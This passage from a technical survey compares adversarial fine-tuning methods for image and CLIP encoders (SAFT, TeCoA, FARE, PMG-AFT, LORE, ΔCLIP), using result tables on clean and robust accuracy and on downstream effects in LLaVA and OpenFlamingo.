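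Full fine-tuning nevertheless has higher clean accuracy in every row, and higher robust accuracy in all but the first. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, compared with the network trained without attacks, clean accuracy is 11.22 points lower with full fine-tuning and 13.71 points lower with SAFT (calculated). SAFT therefore improves the trade-off only compared with low-rank adapters. With TRADES as the training loss, SAFT has slightly higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning (87.00% against 86.24%) and slightly lower AutoAttack accuracy (41.04% against 41.38%).

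Freezing most of the weights evidently doesn't preserve clean accuracy. When SAFT trained 7% of the weights instead of 1%, clean accuracy rose from 81.51% to 82.66% and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 40.82% to 41.68%. Training a random 5% and freezing the rest gave only 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Changing a few weights can alter the features of every image, and the frozen weights can't compensate.

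The weights that SAFT selects also matter for clean images. Setting the top 5% to zero in the fully fine-tuned ViT-B lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Adversarial training confined to these weights therefore still changes weights that clean predictions depend on.

SAFT's practical advantage is that it uses less memory. For ViT-B, it reduced peak use by about 15% compared with full fine-tuning (calculated), but training took the same time. Even the fully fine-tuned ViT-B is a weak baseline. Pan and Yao's much smaller ResNet-18, trained from scratch with ordinary PGD training, had higher clean accuracy (85.35%) and AutoAttack accuracy (44.33%) on CIFAR-10.

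## Fine-tuning image-text encoders and zero-shot accuracy

An ordinary classifier can only choose among the classes in its training data. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts, can choose among any classes a user writes down. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ each turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and training gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. To classify an image x, the user writes a text t_k for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image embedding:

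$$\text{predicted class} = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big)$$

If the cosine similarity is 0.28 for "cat" and 0.21 for "dog", the prediction is "cat". Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on a dataset whose labelled examples the model did not train on.

Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce clean accuracy both on the dataset used for tuning and on the many other datasets that the original encoder could already classify.

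### Tuning with and without labels

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It freezes the text encoder and adversarially trains the image encoder on labelled ImageNet images, with the embedded class names as the output layer:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

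They report that this raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, use neither labels nor texts. Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, φ_org, and trains the new one to give each attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \; \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

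This resembles the feature penalty in ARREST, but here it is the entire loss.

FARE should preserve more clean behaviour because the adversary can choose δ = 0, so the loss also limits how far the embedding of a clean image can move. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small movement can't change the similarity to any text t by much:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

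Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.1. Then no similarity can change by more than 0.02, so "cat" still scores higher than "dog" in the example above. The bound holds for any class name, whereas TeCoA's loss covers only the 1,000 ImageNet classes. TeCoA's loss doesn't penalize giving two models of sports car the same embedding, because ImageNet puts both in the class "sports car".

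TeCoA also doesn't constrain the length of the embedding, since cosine similarity depends only on direction. Changes in length don't affect CLIP's own predictions, but they can degrade the output of a language model that takes the embeddings as input.

The measured drift is consistent with this argument. On 500 ImageNet images, the average squared distance between the new and original clean embeddings was 236.9 for TeCoA and 32.7 for FARE when both were trained at 2/255, and 292.7 and 47.6 at 4/255.

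### Clean and robust zero-shot accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues used each method to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack's two self-adjusting PGD attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The last three columns show averages over 13 datasets that were not used to tune either method.

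| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet at 2/255 (%) | ImageNet at 4/255 (%) | Other datasets, clean (%) | Others at 2/255 (%) | Others at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
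| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On the other datasets, TeCoA loses 13.1 points of clean accuracy when trained at 2/255 and 18.9 at 4/255, while FARE loses 6.1 and 12.0 (all calculated). At 2/255, FARE gets part of this advantage by giving up robustness, since its robust accuracy under the stronger attack is 6.5 points lower than TeCoA's. At 4/255, FARE is ahead on all three measures.

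One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, slightly distorts the averages. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and all four tuned encoders score about 50% on clean images, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the two encoders trained at 4/255 have almost identical robust accuracy at that budget, 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, but FARE has 62.1% clean accuracy and TeCoA 54.6% (calculated). FARE therefore loses about 7.5 points less clean accuracy than TeCoA on unseen datasets.

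The loss varies a lot between datasets. At 4/255, clean accuracy at identifying car models falls from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it falls from 62.6% to between 18.3% and 26.1% with all four tuned encoders, so keeping the embeddings of ImageNet photographs in place doesn't preserve accuracy on images that look very different.

On ImageNet itself, TeCoA does better than FARE because it trains on the labels. At 2/255, its clean accuracy is 5.3 points higher than that of the original CLIP, which never trained on ImageNet's labels. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned on the same labels without attacks would probably be more accurate than TeCoA.

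The training recipe also affects clean accuracy. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder at 1/255, the original TeCoA checkpoint has 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.3% for a version that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with their own settings. On the other datasets, the retrained TeCoA encoder has 53.1% clean accuracy and 38.2% robust accuracy at 1/255, while FARE has 60.5% and 38.0%. FARE again gains clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness at 1/255, but at 2/255 its robust accuracy is 20.1%, compared with 26.6% for TeCoA.

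### Staying close to the original predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep TeCoA's loss and add two terms. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(x+\delta),\, P_{\text{org}}(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(x+\delta),\, P(x)\big)$$

where P gives the probabilities that the tuned encoder assigns to the training classes and P_org gives those of the original encoder. The first added term keeps the tuned encoder's predictions close to the original's on the same attacked image. The original isn't robust, but the attack targets the encoder in training and may not fool the original to the same extent. The second added term is a stability penalty like the one in TRADES.

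They tuned a ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. They also fine-tuned CLIP without attacks, which provides the baseline missing from the ImageNet comparison. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255. The averages in the last column are calculated from the reported results.

| Encoder | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | 15 other datasets (%) |
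|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.03 / 0.00 | 60.2 / 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned without attacks | 58.59 / – | 54.5 / – |
| TeCoA | 48.83 / 16.99 | 46.9 / 9.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.87 / 13.39 | 56.3 / 18.2 |

Fine-tuning without attacks already lowers zero-shot accuracy by 5.7 points, so only part of TeCoA's 13.4-point loss comes from the attacks. PMG-AFT loses 3.9 points and is more robust than TeCoA, which is clearly a better trade-off on unseen datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, PMG-AFT has lower clean accuracy and robustness than TeCoA, and its clean accuracy is 11.72 points below that of the encoder tuned without attacks. All differences in this paragraph are calculated.

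Over all 16 datasets, adding the term that refers to the original encoder raised clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28% and robust accuracy (under ten-step PGD) from 26.96% to 28.44%. Adding the stability term as well made the more usual trade-off, raising robust accuracy to 32.04% but lowering clean accuracy to 55.72%.

These results depend on the tuning dataset. *AGFT* (2026) points out that PMG-AFT's default settings come from a smaller dataset and may not suit ImageNet, so ImageNet comparisons that use them could be unfair. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tuned PMG-AFT on ImageNet and found that its clean accuracy there exceeded the original CLIP's. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 was 39.42% on ImageNet but averaged 19.66% on four variants of the dataset. The paper's own method, which tunes on image-text pairs from the web, reached 31.15% on ImageNet and averaged 20.64% on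 the variants. Much of PMG-AFT's extra robustness on ImageNet therefore doesn't extend to other kinds of images.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces class names with detailed image descriptions during adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. It reports the best robustness on 12 of 16 zero-shot datasets and state-of-the-art clean accuracy. But the best clean accuracy among robust encoders can still be well below that of the original CLIP.

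### A limit on how far clean embeddings can move

At large budgets, FARE struggles to reduce its loss, and the clean embeddings drift early in training. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, add an explicit limit to FARE's objective:

$$\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\big\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

A small extra network gives each image a weight for its clean drift. Training raises the weight when the drift exceeds the limit and lowers it when the drift is below the limit. A larger value of the constant ρ allows more drift in exchange for more robustness.

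The limit alone does little to guarantee accuracy. It keeps every cosine similarity within 2√ρ of its original value, but at ρ = 0.1 this allows a change of up to 0.63 (calculated), far more than the 0.07 that separated "cat" from "dog" in the earlier example. Whether LORE preserves accuracy therefore has to be measured.

The next table compares LORE with FARE on a ViT-B/32 tuned on ImageNet, using the two attacks and 13 other datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the training budget. The original CLIP has 59.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 64.0% on the other datasets.

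| Training budget | ImageNet, FARE (%) | ImageNet, LORE (%) | Other datasets, FARE (%) | Other datasets, LORE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.6 / 27.8 | 57.4 / 32.9 | 60.0 / 35.6 | 60.5 / 38.7 |
| 2/255 | 52.9 / 19.3 | 55.7 / 24.0 | 54.1 / 26.7 | 57.0 / 29.6 |
| 4/255 | 42.6 / 10.7 | 50.1 / 17.8 | 44.7 / 18.2 | 50.2 / 22.5 |

LORE has higher clean and robust accuracy than FARE in every row, most clearly at 4/255. But the FARE baseline is weak at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder with FARE at 4/255 and got 48.6% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy on the datasets other than ImageNet. LORE's lead over that encoder is only 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy (calculated). On ImageNet, their encoder got 51.1% clean and 14.8% robust accuracy. LORE has slightly lower clean accuracy there and higher robustness.

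Khodabandeh and colleagues found a larger gain with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. They added a fixed ImageNet classification layer to a small DINOv2 encoder and tuned the encoder at 4/255. FARE reached 69.2% clean accuracy and 30.7% under AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD at 4/255, while LORE reached 77.3% and 30.3%. LORE's clean accuracy was therefore 8.1 points higher at nearly equal robustness, but the same researchers trained both encoders, so this FARE baseline may also be weak.

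### Adversarial pretraining from scratch

All these methods add robustness to an encoder after standard pretraining. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses adversarial training from the start to produce an image encoder called ΔCLIP. The training perturbs each image to match the wrong captions and teaches the encoder to match it with the right one. ΔCLIP was trained on DataComp-1B with a schedule like the one described earlier for web-scale classifiers, increasing from two PGD steps to four.

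The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255. The averages over the five ImageNet variants are calculated. These variants include drawings, sketches and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | Five ImageNet variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 76.6 / 0.0 | 74.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255, ViT-L/14 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 50.4 / 24.6 |
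| FARE, 4/255, ViT-L/14 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 53.3 / 21.4 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14, 336-pixel images | 74.8 / 60.0 | 67.1 / 50.6 |

ΔCLIP is far more robust than the fine-tuned encoders and much more accurate on the variants. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness requires little or no loss of clean performance, but their comparison can't establish that because ΔCLIP is a larger network, trained on more than twice as many images, with additional synthetic captions and a captioning loss. A standard ViT-H/14 trained in the same way might have much better clean performance.

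The difference in data also makes some of the drops in accuracy hard to interpret. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for the original CLIP. But a standard ViT-L/14 trained on a different web collection, LAION-400M, reaches 46.5%, so most of the drop might come from the data rather than from adversarial training.

### Captioning and answering questions about images

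Some vision-language models, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, pass CLIP's image embeddings to a language model that writes captions or answers questions. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in both models with a robust one, without retraining the rest of either model. The table gives LLaVA's clean score, then its score under a series of attacks at 4/255. The captioning scores use CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people and can exceed 100. The other two columns give accuracy on questions about images, and TextVQA's questions require reading text in the picture.

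| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | TextVQA (%) | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 / 30.3 | 57.1 / 15.3 | 24.1 / 8.8 | 66.9 / 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 17.5 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 |
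| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 |

At 2/255, FARE loses 31% to 40% as much clean performance as TeCoA (calculated) and scores slightly higher under attack on all four tasks. At 4/255, it loses about half as much. Here too, FARE reduces the clean loss at roughly equal robustness. The pattern is similar for OpenFlamingo, whose average clean score over the four tasks falls from 53.0 to 47.5 with FARE at 4/255 and to 41.9 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, it scores 14.3 with FARE and 13.7 with TeCoA.

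With FARE at 4/255, LLaVA loses 26% of its clean accuracy on TextVQA, the largest relative loss, and 8% on VQAv2, the smallest (calculated). TextVQA questions can depend on small lettering, and Salman and colleagues' experiments suggest that robust networks lose such fine detail first. The language model may be able to guess many VQAv2 answers from the question and the coarse features of the image.

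A robust encoder also makes LLaVA more likely to report objects that aren't there. On POPE, which tests for these errors using unaltered images, LLaVA's F1 score falls from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE at 4/255 and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions with unaltered images falls less, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE and 59.9% with TeCoA.

A larger language model doesn't make up for the loss. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, FARE at 4/255 lowers the COCO score from 119.1 to 101.4, a bigger drop than with the 7-billion-parameter version. Some of the loss may occur because the language model was trained on the old embeddings and doesn't match the new ones. Retraining the connection between the image encoder and the language model would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

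Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its encoder. In a second version, they also adversarially perturbed the images while training LLaVA to answer. They report robustness gains over earlier models of about 30% on captioning and 20% on visual question answering, with clean performance close to that of standard models. When they used the same adversarial training on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the model failed completely.
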